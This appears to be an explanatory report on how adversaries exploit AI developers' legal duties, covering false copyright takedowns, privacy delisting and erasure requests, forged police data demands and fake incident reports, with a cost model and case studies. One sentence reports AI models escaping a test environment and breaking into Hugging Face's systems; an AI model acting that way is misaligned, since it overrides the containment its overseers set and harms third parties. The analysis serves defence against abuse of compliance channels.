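# How adversaries can exploit the legal duties of AI developers

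## Duties AI developers cannot refuse, and why they can be exploited

Companies that build and run AI models have mandatory duties, which are legal obligations to act on certain demands or events, with a penalty for failing to act. They must take down unlawful material, erase personal data, report serious incidents to government, answer official requests for user data and admit auditors. Lawmakers created these duties to protect the public, but a hostile party can exploit them by making a false request, which is a demand under a mandatory duty from someone who knows that the claim, or the identity given, is untrue. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) catalogued ways in which companies might keep to the letter of the EU's AI Act while defeating its purpose. False requests instead let an outsider gain from a company's compliance with the law.

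In June 2026 Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism, ran an article on Clickout Media, a marketing company that had bought three sports news sites and introduced AI-generated reporters whose stories were full of errors. An entity calling itself DRF Corp then sent Google a takedown notice, a formal claim that hosted or linked material is unlawful and must be removed. DRF Corp alleged that Press Gazette had copied its content word for word, and cited a Reddit post about online casinos as the original. Google removed the article from its search results, though the page itself stayed online. This was the second such removal in 2026 of Press Gazette's reporting on Clickout Media (Ponsford, 2026, *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search*). Google had restored the article by 2 July.

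### The main duties

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) sets the U.S. rules for copyright takedowns, found in section 512 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*. Companies that host or link to other people's material get a safe harbour, or protection from liability, only if they follow a set procedure that includes prompt removal after a takedown notice. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives services 48 hours after a notice to remove intimate images published without consent, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced this limit since 19 May 2026. The Act covers services that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content, as the Free Speech Coalition's *Reminder* to its members explains. It could therefore apply to an AI developer that runs a public feed of users' images or videos, but probably not to a plain chatbot.

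An erasure request is a person's legal demand that an organisation delete data about them. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure, subject to exceptions.

Duties to report incidents are newer. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report any critical safety incident. New York's version takes effect in January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares its penalties with California's. Illinois's law takes effect at the same time and adds a yearly outside audit from 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026). Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, according to the Future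 of Life Institute's summary.

Official demands for user data usually come with a warrant or another court document, but police can make an emergency data request without one by citing danger to life. US copyright law also lets a private party who has sent a takedown notice ask a court clerk for a subpoena that orders the service provider to identify the alleged infringer. The clerk must issue the subpoena if the papers are in order.

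Outsiders cannot trigger an audit, though they can trigger the other duties. Illinois also requires the auditor to be independent, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The EU's AI Act has a similar but more intrusive measure, which requires member states to let their authorities inspect real-world tests of high-risk systems without warning, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

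| Duty | Who can trigger it | Deadline | Proof required | Penalty for failing to act | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: copyright (US) | Anyone who states that they act for a copyright owner | "Expeditiously"; no fixed number of days | Signature, details of the work and the material, contact details, statement of good faith; only the authority to act is sworn | Loss of safe harbour; if a court then finds the company liable, statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if wilful | U.S. Code; Congressional Research Service |
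| Removal: intimate images (US) | The person shown, or someone authorised to act for them | 48 hours | Signature, location of the image, brief statement of good faith, contact details; nothing sworn | Up to $53,088 per violation | U.S. Congress; FTC |
| Erasure (EU) | Anyone whose personal data the organisation holds | One month, which the organisation can extend by two | No set proof; the organisation may ask for more identification if it has reasonable doubts | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | GDPR, Articles 12, 17 and 83 |
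| Incident reporting (California; New York and Illinois from January 2027) | The incident itself, once the developer learns of it; members of the public can also report one to the state | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois; 24 hours where there is imminent danger to life | In California and New York: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million, then $3 million, in New York and Illinois | California Legislature; Morrison Foerster; Levi and colleagues |
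| Official data demands: emergency request (US) | Police, or someone who can pass for police | None fixed; the sender presses for an immediate answer | No court papers | None under federal law, which permits disclosure in an emergency but does not compel it | Stored Communications Act |
| Official data demands: copyright subpoena (US) | Anyone who states that they act for a copyright owner | "Expeditiously" | A copy of the takedown notice and a sworn statement of purpose | The same as for other civil subpoenas | U.S. Code |
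| Audit (Illinois, from 2028) | The statute, for developers with revenue above $500 million | Once a year | The auditor must show technical competence and independence | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Levi and colleagues; Crowell & Moring |

Two of these duties are weaker than they sound. A company may lawfully refuse an emergency data request, and it may ignore copyright notices if it accepts losing the safe harbour. That loss now matters less. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held, in a case between Sony and the internet provider Cox, that a company is not liable for its customers' copyright infringement merely because it serves the public knowing that some of them will infringe. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) adds that the ruling will also make such suits harder to win against AI companies.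 Two justices warned that internet providers now had little reason to follow the DMCA. However, in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, Suzanne Hengl of Baker Botts said that ignoring notices was still risky. Google delisted the Press Gazette article three months after the decision. Attackers can exploit a company's compliance just as well when it comes from habit or caution as when the law requires it.

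### What makes a duty exploitable

Victims are strangers to the company, so the intake channel (the form, portal or address for requests or reports) has to be open to strangers. This also gives attackers the access they need first. Waugh (2026) found in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* that anyone can file a copyright notice with Google without proving who they are. Any member of the public can use California's incident channel by filling in four items.

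Short deadlines reduce the time for checking requests. A 48-hour deadline can run entirely over a weekend, and an emergency request allows much less time. TechSpot, citing Wired, reports that Charter Communications, a US cable company, handed over a customer's name, home address and phone numbers within minutes of receiving a forged email from a supposed Florida police officer.

The law also requires little proof. A person requesting removal of an intimate image signs a statement of good faith, but not under oath. In a copyright notice, the sender swears only to their authority to act for the owner, and supports the claim of infringement with a statement of good faith.

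Penalties also encourage companies to comply. A company that refuses a valid request may face a fine or a lawsuit, while both removal statutes protect a company that removes material in good faith, even if the material turns out to be lawful. The DMCA sets some conditions on this protection when the company hosts the material for a customer.

Finally, a request can be much easier to send than to check. Filing a copyright notice is free, and Waugh found freelancers who would do it for as little as €20. DRF Corp had filed more than 10,000 notices. Waugh also cites research suggesting that about 100 reviewers at Google deal with more than a million copyright requests a day. Reading every request by hand in an eight-hour shift would leave them less than three seconds for each. Google says the vast majority of its removals come from senders with a record of valid notices. That may explain how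 so few reviewers cope, but it did not stop the notice against Press Gazette.

Of the duties in the table, removal has all of these features, while audits have almost none because the developer chooses the auditor and knows when the audit will happen. Incident reporting has some of them. An outsider can send the state a fabricated report, but the California office that receives it is not required to read it.

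### A model of the company's choice

A short calculation shows why a sensible company may comply without looking. Let p be the chance that a request is valid, F the penalty for ignoring a valid one, c the company's own cost of removal, and r the cost of reviewing one request. The company has three options:

- Comply unread, at a cost of c.
- Refuse unread, at an expected cost of pF.
- Review, then remove only if the request is valid, at an expected cost of r + pc.

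Reviewing a request is cheaper than complying without review when r + pc < c, that is, when r < (1 − p)c. Suppose that half of all requests are valid, that removal costs $2, and that F is $53,088, the maximum penalty for an intimate image. Complying without review then costs $2 per request, refusing without review costs $26,544 on average, and reviewing costs r plus $1 on average. Review is the cheapest option only if r is less than $1, which pays for two minutes of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour.

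The values of p and c are illustrative, and F is a maximum that few violations would reach. But the result hardly depends on F, because with these values of p and c, complying costs less than refusing whenever F is above $4. If the FTC pursued only one failure in a thousand, the expected penalty for ignoring a valid request would be about $53, and refusing requests unread would still cost about $27 each, compared with $2 for complying. Delisting a page costs so little that even a small legal risk outweighs it, which may partly explain why the Supreme Court's ruling did not change Google's behaviour.

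The problem also persists when a flood of false requests gives the company reason to be suspicious. As the share of valid requests (p) falls towards zero, the maximum value of review rises only from $1 to $2. Refusing requests unread becomes cheaper than complying with them unread only when fewer than one in 26,544 is valid.

The model also understates the cost of review because it leaves out reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly rejected 1% of valid requests, the expected cost of each review would rise by about $265 at the full penalty, and a company would do better to remove everything without review.

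These calculations leave out the loss, L, to the person whose material is removed. If the company had to bear that loss, complying without review would cost c + (1 − p)L, and review would save money whenever its cost, r, was less than (1 − p)(c + L). With L at $500, the limit on r rises from $1 to $251, enough to pay a trained person to look carefully. Because the law protects good-faith removal, the company does not bear L. This leads to over-removal, the removal of lawful material because removing it is safer for the company than refusing. The DMCA partly remedies this by letting the affected party file a counter-notice, a formal reply asking for the removed material to be restored.

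All this holds for a cheap deletion, such as a link or an image, but it may not hold when the thing to be removed is part of a model. Developers cannot simply delete one person's data from a trained network. They would have to retrain it or use machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on certain data. The data to be removed is called the forget set, and a hostile requester would try to influence what goes into it. If c were $1 million, reviewing a request would be better than complying without reading it, as long as the review cost less than $500,000. A company in that position has good reason to read requests closely, contest them, or look for something cheaper than real removal, such as a filter on the model's answers. The attacker then needs a request that can pass close review, but each successful request does more damage.

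### What attackers want, and how strong the evidence is

The evidence comes in four grades. "Documented against an AI developer" means there is a record of someone abusing a duty that a company owed in its work on AI models or products. "Documented elsewhere" means the record concerns another kind of business, such as a search engine or a phone company. The Press Gazette case belongs in this grade, although Google also develops AI, because the notice was aimed at its search engine. "Shown in an experiment" means researchers produced the effect under test conditions, for instance by sending hostile deletion requests to their own model. "Inferred" means the claim follows from the wording of a law, from incentives or from a parallel case, without a recorded instance. The cost model is inferred, as are the links drawn below between an attacker's aims and a developer's safety work.

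An attacker may use false copyright notices to suppress information. In Nicaragua, media outlets received copyright claims for publishing speeches by President Daniel Ortega, and Waugh reports that it took time to get the videos back. False notices could also hide public analysis of AI failures when people most need it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Much of the useful analysis came from outside experts in posts and blogs, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

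Other adversaries want to extract information. They can forge a police demand or send an access request in somebody else's name. An access request is a person's legal demand for a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. These disclosures can lead to physical harm. 404 Media reported that Verizon, a US phone company, gave a woman's data to a stalker posing as a police officer, who then drove with a knife to where he believed she lived. AI developers store users' long and often intimate conversations with AI models, as well as the names of people who report dangerous model behaviour. Protecting the people who report is itself a safety task, because a tester who fears exposure may stop reporting.

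An attacker can exhaust a company without any single request succeeding, because staff must deal with them all. The most exposed task is incident response, where a few specialists have to decide quickly which reports describe a real failure. Arnold and Llerena say mandatory reporting is meant to close the gap between what companies and governments know about the companies' models. Fabricated reports would widen that gap if they delayed the genuine ones.

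The last aim is to coerce a company by threatening it with demands, or offering to withdraw them, in exchange for something else. A banned user might want an account back, or a rival might want a release delayed. The pressure would then affect decisions about safeguards, enforcement of usage rules and the timing of releases. How much pressure an adversary can apply depends on the duty. Under California's incident law, only the Attorney General can sue, and a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the large developers it applies to, so a private blackmailer can threaten little except publicity. Removal duties give a blackmailer more leverage, because he or she can trigger the removal deadline without any official's help.

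## False copyright notices

Attackers have abused copyright takedown notices for years. Much of the evidence is public because Google sends copies of the notices it receives to Lumen, an archive that Google describes as a project of Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet & Society. Journalists and researchers have used Lumen to identify notices from invented companies, people posing as newsrooms, and senders who named an unrelated article as the stolen original.

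### From notice to removal

Under section 512 of the U.S. Code, the sender writes to an agent whose contact details the host or search engine has published. The notice must contain, at least in substance:

- the signature of someone with authority to act for the copyright owner;
- the name or location of the copyrighted work;
- the material to be removed, with enough detail for the company to find it (for a search engine, the link);
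- the sender's contact details;
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that neither the owner nor the law permits the use;
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner.

The claim of copying is not made under oath, so a company that owns the text of its marketing page would not commit perjury by falsely claiming that a critical article copies it. Someone who invents a company or poses as a newsroom does swear falsely, but the threat of perjury does little to deter a person nobody can identify. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute told Waugh that filing a false claim is a felony, but under Section 512 only some false claims are perjury.

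The company can usually disregard a notice that leaves out something essential. But if the notice identifies the work, the material and the sender, the company must try to contact the sender for the missing information. Otherwise, a court may treat the faulty notice as evidence that the company knew of the infringement.

Section 512 does not require a company that receives a complete notice to check whether the claim is true. Google's *Complaint* (2023), filed in a lawsuit against two alleged abusers, describes the company's procedure. Its web form asks for a name, an email address, a country, a link to the original work and the links to be removed. The sender ticks three boxes and types a signature that must match the name. The form requires a Google account, but a notice sent by post or email does not. Staff and software then review the request. According to Google, "a fraudulent takedown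 request often has the same effect as a legitimate one", because a request with all the required elements will probably lead to removal.

The protection for good-faith removal gives every recipient of a notice a reason to remove material before checking the claim, but a host keeps that protection only if it promptly tells the customer about the removal and follows the counter-notice procedure. Section 512 usually does not require a search engine to notify the owner of a delisted site, because the owner is not its subscriber. Press Gazette heard nothing from Google about either of its removals and learned of both from search specialists who were following the story.

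Google rejects copyright notices much more aggressively than most sites do, according to Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026). Other sites might have more readily accepted the false notices that Google accepted.

### Back-dated copies and borrowed names

An attacker who wants to claim that an article was copied needs an older text that resembles it, and the easiest way to get one is to copy the article and backdate the copy. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) describes a case involving the British think-tank itself. On 23 November 2023 it published an article criticising Mogul Press, a public-relations firm. Copies appeared on two other websites, one at a web address dated 4 November. Two claimants, "LMG Media Group" and "Lamar Media Corporation", then told Google that the think-tank had stolen the text from them.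 The think-tank believes that neither company exists. It got the article back into Google's results by filing a counter-notice.

Both notices contained the odd phrase "completely infringing". The think-tank searched Lumen for the phrase and found 180 notices with identical text from entities with names ending in "Media Corporation", all apparently invented. The notices targeted reports of sexual misconduct allegations, court records, reviews of a financial adviser and news that a solicitor had been struck off. At least six of the entities claimed to own the same report about the solicitor. In another notice, the supposed original was a list of lawsuits filed in Harris County, Texas, on 31 January 2022, but its web address contained the date 30 January. A program could have caught the competing ownership claims or the conflicting dates without judging copyright.

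The figure of 180 is the number of notices sent, not the number of pages Google removed. No one knows who paid for the notices. The former solicitor and both his law firms denied involvement, and the think-tank believed them. It noted that other investigators had already exposed a Spanish company, Eliminalia, for selling the same back-dating technique as a service. Google told the think-tank that its reviewers and software look for signs of abuse, including back-dating.

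The method still worked a year later. In March 2025 the newsroom Investigate Europe and its partners linked a gambling company, Soft2bet, to more than 100 blacklisted betting sites. Google then received more than 50 false notices about the story, according to *Frivolous Google copyright claims ‘censor’ Investigate Europe gambling exposé* (Peigné, 2025). Some senders had posted back-dated copies of critical reports on Tumblr. They deleted the copies once Google had delisted the real articles, so anyone who checked the claim later would have found a dead link.

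In 39 of the notices, the sender posed as Investigate Europe and accused its partners, or anyone who quoted the findings, of copying its work. This impersonation is harder to detect than an invented company because Investigate Europe exists and did write the original. Its partners had published the same findings, so a reviewer who compared the texts might well have seen a resemblance. The reviewer would have had to ask Investigate Europe whether it had sent the notice.

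Articles by partners in Malta, Poland, Greece and Estonia disappeared from Google's results, but Investigate Europe's own version did not. In Estonia, someone had bought a promotional feature about Soft2bet on the news site Delfi six days before the notice against Delfi's article arrived. People who searched for Delfi's coverage of the company then found the advertisement instead of the investigation. The partners got their articles restored, but more false notices soon followed. Soft2bet did not answer questions about whether it knew of the complaints.

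### Bulk filing against competitors

Businesses also have a motive to use false notices against each other, because a shop that disappears from search results loses customers to its competitors. In 2018, TorrentFreak's *‘Impostors’ Manipulate Google With Fake Takedown Requests* described senders who posed as Disney, Netflix and the anti-piracy firms that work for such companies. Some made revealing mistakes, such as one that used the name "Walt Disney LTD" and presented Disney as the agent of a Russian company, when an agent would normally act for Disney. Many of the targets were pirate sites, apparently reported by rival pirate sites, but a furniture store also accused a competitor. Google recognised some of the impostors and ignored their requests, but missed others.

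The best-documented case of this kind is Google's 2023 lawsuit against Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, two men believed to live in Vietnam. Google alleged that they used at least 65 accounts to send thousands of false notices against more than 117,000 URLs, mostly belonging to online T-shirt shops. It suspected that their notices against more than half a million other URLs were also false. The men seemed to be connected with T-shirt sites of their own.

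According to Google, they claimed to represent Amazon, NBC News, the Los Angeles Lakers, Taylor Swift and Elon Musk. In Musk's name, they objected to a shirt with the words "Pharmacy Technician". They sometimes entered "TESTTT" or "this is funny game" as the company name. Google's system still removed "a significant number" of the pages for a time. Google also linked one of the men to a YouTube video that advertised fake copyright complaints as a way to reach the top of its search results in three minutes.

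A large retailer that advertised with Google suffered the most damage. Between August and December 2022, the men reported more than 35,000 of its URLs. Google estimated that the retailer and its sellers lost over $5 million and that Google itself lost $2 million to $3 million. Google's own loss works out to roughly $57 to $86 per reported URL, compared with the $2 per removal used in the earlier cost model. Careful review would have been worth its cost to Google here because Google lost money along with the retailer. It doesn't lose money in the same way when a blog post or news report is removed, so attackers who target those are less likely to be sued by Google.

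The two men never came to court, so nobody tested these allegations at trial. In *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted Google a default judgment that permanently barred the men from sending Google false notices and from opening new accounts. Google had sued partly under a clause of section 512 that lets victims claim damages for a knowing falsehood, but TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* reported that Google ultimately asked for no money. TorrentFreak doubted that the ruling would do much to deter other scammers.

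### The removals of 2026

The false notices that became public in 2026 were often cruder than those based on a back-dated copy. In March, Press Gazette published an investigation into how Clickout Media bought respected news sites and used their standing in search results to promote online casinos. Google delisted the investigation within days, after somebody using the name "US Hub" claimed that it copied a 2024 article in The Verge. That article was about Google's own action against such practices. A follow-up in another trade publication, Search Engine Land, also disappeared from search results. Google restored the Press Gazette investigation about a day after the outlet asked for comment, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s DMCA Removal System Is Being Exploited To Erase Real Pages*.

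The second removal, in June, involved DRF Corp and the Reddit post about casinos. Both senders accused Press Gazette of "copying our entire content word for word, including all images". Google had reversed the first removal three months earlier, yet it accepted a notice with the same wording against the same publication's coverage of the same company. Freelancers sell takedowns and may reuse a template, so the shared wording does not prove that one person wrote both notices. The sender who impersonated Investigate Europe in 2025 had begun in much the same way, with a complaint that "the infringing news website has blatantly disregarded copyright law".

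Some of DRF Corp's more than 10,000 requests may have been valid, and Google may not have removed every page they targeted. Waugh established that the notice against Press Gazette was false, but nobody has published a check of the rest.

In the same month, Google removed from its search results a 2022 investigation by Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter on software engineering. The investigation described the collapse of Pollen, an events company that failed to pay its staff and went into administration months after announcing $150 million in new funding. In *Pollen tried to remove my article about CEO Callum Negus-Fancey*, Orosz (2026) traced the removal to a copyright notice from an "Ellie Piee". The sender gave Bouvet Island, an uninhabited Norwegian territory near Antarctica, as a location and alleged that Orosz had copied a New York Post article from the late 1990s called "Band Leader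 Hits Winning Chord". Orosz says that the two articles do not share a single sentence. His headline blames Pollen, but he also writes that he has no information about who filed the notice, and the name on it may be false.

Opening the two links would have shown that the notices against Press Gazette and Orosz were false. Google accepted them anyway, which suggests that its checks gave little weight to whether the texts matched. An attacker may therefore not need a convincing copy.

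Other publishers have reported similar problems. EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, described false plagiarism claims against reporting on a disputed hospitals deal in Malta. In October, Helsinki Times (2026) said false notices had kept some of its articles out of Google's results for months. Search Engine Roundtable, a trade site that sees complaints about false notices daily, says some companies now use them to blackmail website owners. Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, told Waugh that AI and automation had made mass filing easier. A sender can submit 1,000 claims and be satisfied if ten succeed.

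### Why the totals do not give a rate of abuse

Senders of copyright notices reported more than five billion URLs to Google Search in 2025, or about 14 million a day, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Two years earlier, Google put the yearly number at more than 600 million. Google publishes the outcomes for reported URLs, but every outcome category could include false notices.

| Outcome in 2025 | Share of reported URLs | False notices it could include |
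|---|---|---|
| Removed | About 54% (over 2.7 billion) | Those that worked |
| Not in Google's index | About 35% (over 1.7 billion) | Those against pages that Google had not yet crawled, which it then blocks from future results |
| Already reported | About 8% | Repeated attacks on the same page |
| No action | About 3% | Those that Google caught, mixed with honest mistakes |

The 3% does not measure the share of notices that are abusive, because it leaves out every false notice that succeeded and includes errors by honest senders, whose software sometimes reports Wikipedia entries, dictionaries or government websites. TorrentFreak notes that Google usually spots such mistakes when the site is well known, which does little to help small sites.

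The total is also so large that even many false notices would not show up in it. All 117,000 URLs in the Nguyen case would make up about 0.002% of the reports for 2025. If one removal in a thousand were false, Google would have wrongly delisted 2.7 million pages that year, and its published percentages would look the same.

Lumen's archive cannot show how common false notices are. It holds tens of millions of notices, but each proves only that somebody made a request, not that the claim was valid or that the company acted on it, as Search Engine Journal points out. Many companies contribute less than Google does, and Radsch told Waugh that Meta does not index its notices in this way. Some victims never find out about the notices. Radsch also cited research suggesting that false notices have targeted a third of journalists who work in the global south or in exile. That would make abuse common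 among the people most exposed to it, even if it is very rare among URLs, but the figure is secondhand and deserves caution.

The most thorough study of notice quality, *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2017), was first published in 2016. It examined notices sent to Google's web search and image search, and found mistakes by both software and people. Almost a third of the web-search notices and 70% of the image-search notices were of questionable validity. The image-search notices came from individuals and small businesses, and more often targeted blogs, social media and personal websites.

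A questionable notice may be an honest mistake rather than a false request. The researchers' category included notices with formatting errors, links to dead sites, complaints about matters other than copyright, and possible fair use. Joe Karaganis, one of the three researchers, said in TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* that human senders were on average less accurate than automated ones. He thought the problem with automation was that it had made meaningful human review "difficult or impossible". Google now receives far more reports than it did then.

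Defenders of copyright owners objected to how the press used the study. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* pointed out that most of the notices in the sample were sent to Google, so the result could not describe takedown notices in general. In a review of research on over-removal, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) acknowledged that many such studies come from academics or advocates with a particular interest in free expression. It wanted more data from people harmed by unlawful material, including data on how often companies fail to remove it.

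Copyright owners have a strong case that most bulk notices target real piracy. Link-Busters, which works for large book publishers, reported more than 3.2 billion of the URLs in 2025, nearly two-thirds of the total. It mostly targets shadow libraries, which offer pirated books, and TorrentFreak considers its accuracy record good because it leaves other sites alone. The next two senders together reported about 800 million URLs. In the older web-search sample, two-thirds of requests concerned torrent or file-search sites, according to the summary in Copyright Evidence's *Urban, Schofield and Karaganis (2017b)*.

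Copyright owners also do much of the enforcement work. Dominic Young, who runs the payments company Axate, complained to Waugh that owners must search the whole internet for stolen copies, while the uploader and the platform can profit until a notice arrives. A rule that slowed all notices equally would therefore help pirates as well as journalists. The false notices described here came mainly from senders with no track record, or from people impersonating someone who had one.

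### What carries over to AI developers

The evidence for the abuse described above comes from a search engine, and extending it to AI developers is an inference. An AI developer may receive a copyright notice about a file it hosts, a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves), or something a model has written. Section 512 fits some of these better than others.

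The DMCA applies most clearly to hosted files, because its protection for hosts covers material stored "at the direction of a user". That would include documents customers upload, conversations or images they publish on a developer's site, and models and datasets shared on platforms such as Hugging Face. An attacker could use the same six-part notice against any of them. Safety researchers are particularly exposed because they publish test questions, records of model failures and models deliberately trained to misbehave so that others can study them. A false notice could take this material offline just when other developers needed it. The researchers would be in a better position than Press Gazette, because a host that wants full protection must tell them about the removal and consider their counter-notice.

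Model weights hosted on someone else's platform are more vulnerable to false notices than an article is. A claimant could allege that a model contains copies of its books. A reviewer can compare two articles in a minute, but can't find a book's text by opening a file of weights. Checking the claim would require experiments to see whether the model reproduces the text, and even then the legal question might remain open. Review would be expensive for the host, while removing the download would cost almost nothing. Under the cost model, the host therefore has a strong incentive to comply without checking, and whoever trained the model bears the loss.

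When a developer runs its own model on its own computers, the safe harbour for hosts probably does not cover the weights, because the developer has not stored them for a user. The developer therefore loses no safe harbour protection by refusing to comply with a false notice, which amounts to a threat to sue. Changing the model would cost so much that close legal review is worthwhile. Ignoring a notice that might be valid would still be risky, because a court might later treat that as a sign of wilful infringement.

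The law is least settled for chatbot outputs, which users request but the developer's model composes. According to Techdirt, a Munich court held in 2026 that the AI-written summaries above Google's search results are Google's own content. That case concerned false statements under German law and does not decide how American courts will read section 512, but the same reasoning would put generated text outside a safe harbour meant for material that users supply. Links in a chatbot's answer, however, resemble search results, so the rules for search engines might apply to them.

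Attackers could also provoke the infringement they report. Radsch told Waugh of reports that American police had played popular songs during arrests so that copyright filters or takedown notices would remove any video of the scene. Similarly, someone could prompt a chatbot to recite a copyrighted text and then report the output while posing as the copyright owner. Because the copying would be real, examining the output would not reveal that the sender had lied about their identity.

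A developer cannot recall answers its model has already given, so it would probably respond to a notice by adding a filter to stop the model from producing the disputed text again. If the notice relied on a back-dated copy of an analysis of an AI accident, for example, the filter could stop the model from quoting the real analysis to anyone. When Google removes a search result over copyright, it says so at the bottom of the results page and links to the notice. A chatbot filter need not come with any such disclosure, and no page would go missing to alert the author of the analysis.

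## Search delisting and personal-data requests

European data protection law lets people ask for delisting, or removal from search results, on the grounds that the results intrude on their privacy. Someone who wants an accurate article about them removed from Google's results can therefore request this without pretending to have written the article. The same law also lets people ask an organisation to erase the data it holds about them or send them a copy.

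### From Google Spain to Article 17

Mario Costeja González, a Spanish man, objected that Google searches for his name returned two newspaper notices from 1998 about an auction of his property over debts he had since settled. In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in his favour in the Google Spain case. The newspaper could leave the notices online, but Google was responsible for the personal data in its results. A person could therefore ask Google to remove links from searches for their name if the information was inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, unless the public's interest in the information outweighed the person's privacy.

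The GDPR has governed these requests since 2018. Article 17 gives people the right to have their personal data erased when, for example, an organisation no longer needs the data, has used it unlawfully, or has no overriding reason to keep using it after the person objects. The right does not apply where the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information.

*Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google applies the test. Bertram, Bursztein and their colleagues all worked for Google and had access to its records. People in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland can use Google's request form. They must provide a document that verifies their identity, which need not be official, along with the links they want delisted, the searches that lead to them, and a short explanation. At least one person reviews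 every request, and software makes none of the decisions. Reviewers consider whether the request is valid, who is asking, what the page contains and who published it. For example, the public interest weighs more heavily against a politician's request than a private citizen's, and a government record may reflect an official decision to inform the public.

Delisting removes less than a copyright notice does. The page disappears only from searches that include the person's name, and usually only for people searching from Europe. But delisting is harder to detect. Google sends copyright notices to the public Lumen archive, but delisting requests are not published because that would expose what the requester wanted to hide. In the early years Google told a publisher when it had delisted a page, and the publisher could ask it to reconsider, according to *Google Spain v. Gonzáles* (2025). By February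 2024 Google had stopped telling publishers which page was affected, Search Engine Roundtable reported in *Google Removed Details From Right To Be Forgotten EU Takedown Notices* (2024). Readers can't tell either, because Google shows a notice about possible removals on searches for most names, whether or not it has delisted anything.

### How often Google refuses

Google received nearly 180,000 delisting requests in 2024, covering more than 800,000 URLs, according to Surfshark, which sells privacy software. The number of URLs was almost 40% higher than a year earlier. Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026) reported that requests in Poland rose from about 13,800 in 2024 to 24,200 in 2025, and that Google approved about half.

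The share of URLs that Google delists has changed little. *Privacy, freedom of expression, and the right to be forgotten in Europe* (2025) reports that Google had delisted roughly 43% of the URLs it had evaluated by August 2017. Bertram and colleagues covered 3.2 million URLs up to May 2019 and found that 44.5% met the criteria for delisting, so Google had refused 55.5%. Google refuses a much smaller share of copyright requests. It removed 97% of the search results that copyright senders reported in the second half of 2011, and it took no action on only about 3% of the URLs they reported in 2025.

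After 2016, Google rejected about a quarter of delisting requests because of the requester's own mistakes, such as an incomplete link, rather than to protect the public interest. Since July 2017, Google's totals have also left out one form of abuse, spam submitted by automated systems, according to its *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes*.

Google clearly reads these requests, even though it loses as little by delisting a page for privacy as for copyright. One likely reason is volume, since copyright senders reported about 6,000 times as many URLs in 2025 as people asked Google to delist for privacy in 2024. If 100 reviewers each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would have about 15 minutes for each of the 800,000 privacy URLs, but only about a seventh of a second for each copyright URL. The other likely reason is that the Court told search engines to weigh the public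 interest, while under US copyright law they need only act on a complete notice.

The outcome depends heavily on who asks. From 2016 to 2019, Google delisted 77% of the URLs requested by minors, 47% of those requested by private individuals, 13% of those requested by politicians and officials, and none of those requested by companies, which have no right to delisting. It delisted 34.5% of the news pages requested, a lower rate than average.

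The 1,000 most active requesters, 0.2% of the total, submitted 16.3% of the URLs and obtained 23.4% of the delistings. They were mostly law firms and reputation agencies, along with some people who had a large online presence. They averaged more than 500 URLs each, while three-quarters of all requesters asked about five or fewer. These shares imply that Google granted about 64% of the URLs from the top 1,000 and 41% of everyone else's. Professionals may have a higher success rate because they know which links qualify and avoid elementary mistakes. A firm that files hundreds of requests also learns which arguments work, and it can use them for a client who has something to hide.

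### False claims, and true ones that hide something

Some people lie to get search results delisted. A businessman convicted of benefit fraud sent Google documents that appeared to show a court had acquitted him, and Google delisted 150 URLs. He later asked Google to delist reports of another conviction, this time for forging court documents about his acquittal. Only because of this second request did reviewers recheck the documents they had accepted, find that they were also forged, and restore all 150 links. In another case, a man with two recent convictions for domestic violence told Google that the first was "spent", meaning that the law no longer required him to disclose it. He claimed that every page he wanted delisted was about that conviction, but reviewers noticed that some were about the second and refused his request.

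Other requests contain no lies. One executive asked Google to hide an article about their long prison sentence for attempted fraud, and a prominent former politician asked it to hide a Wikipedia page that described a conviction. Google refused both. Better identity checks would not have helped, so keeping those pages in the results required a judgement about the public interest.

That judgement can be hard even when the requester has a sympathetic case. An Italian lawyer argued that he had an automatic right to delisting because a court had dismissed the criminal proceedings against him. Italy's Supreme Court rejected his appeal, according to Hogan Lovells (2026), the law firm that represented Google.

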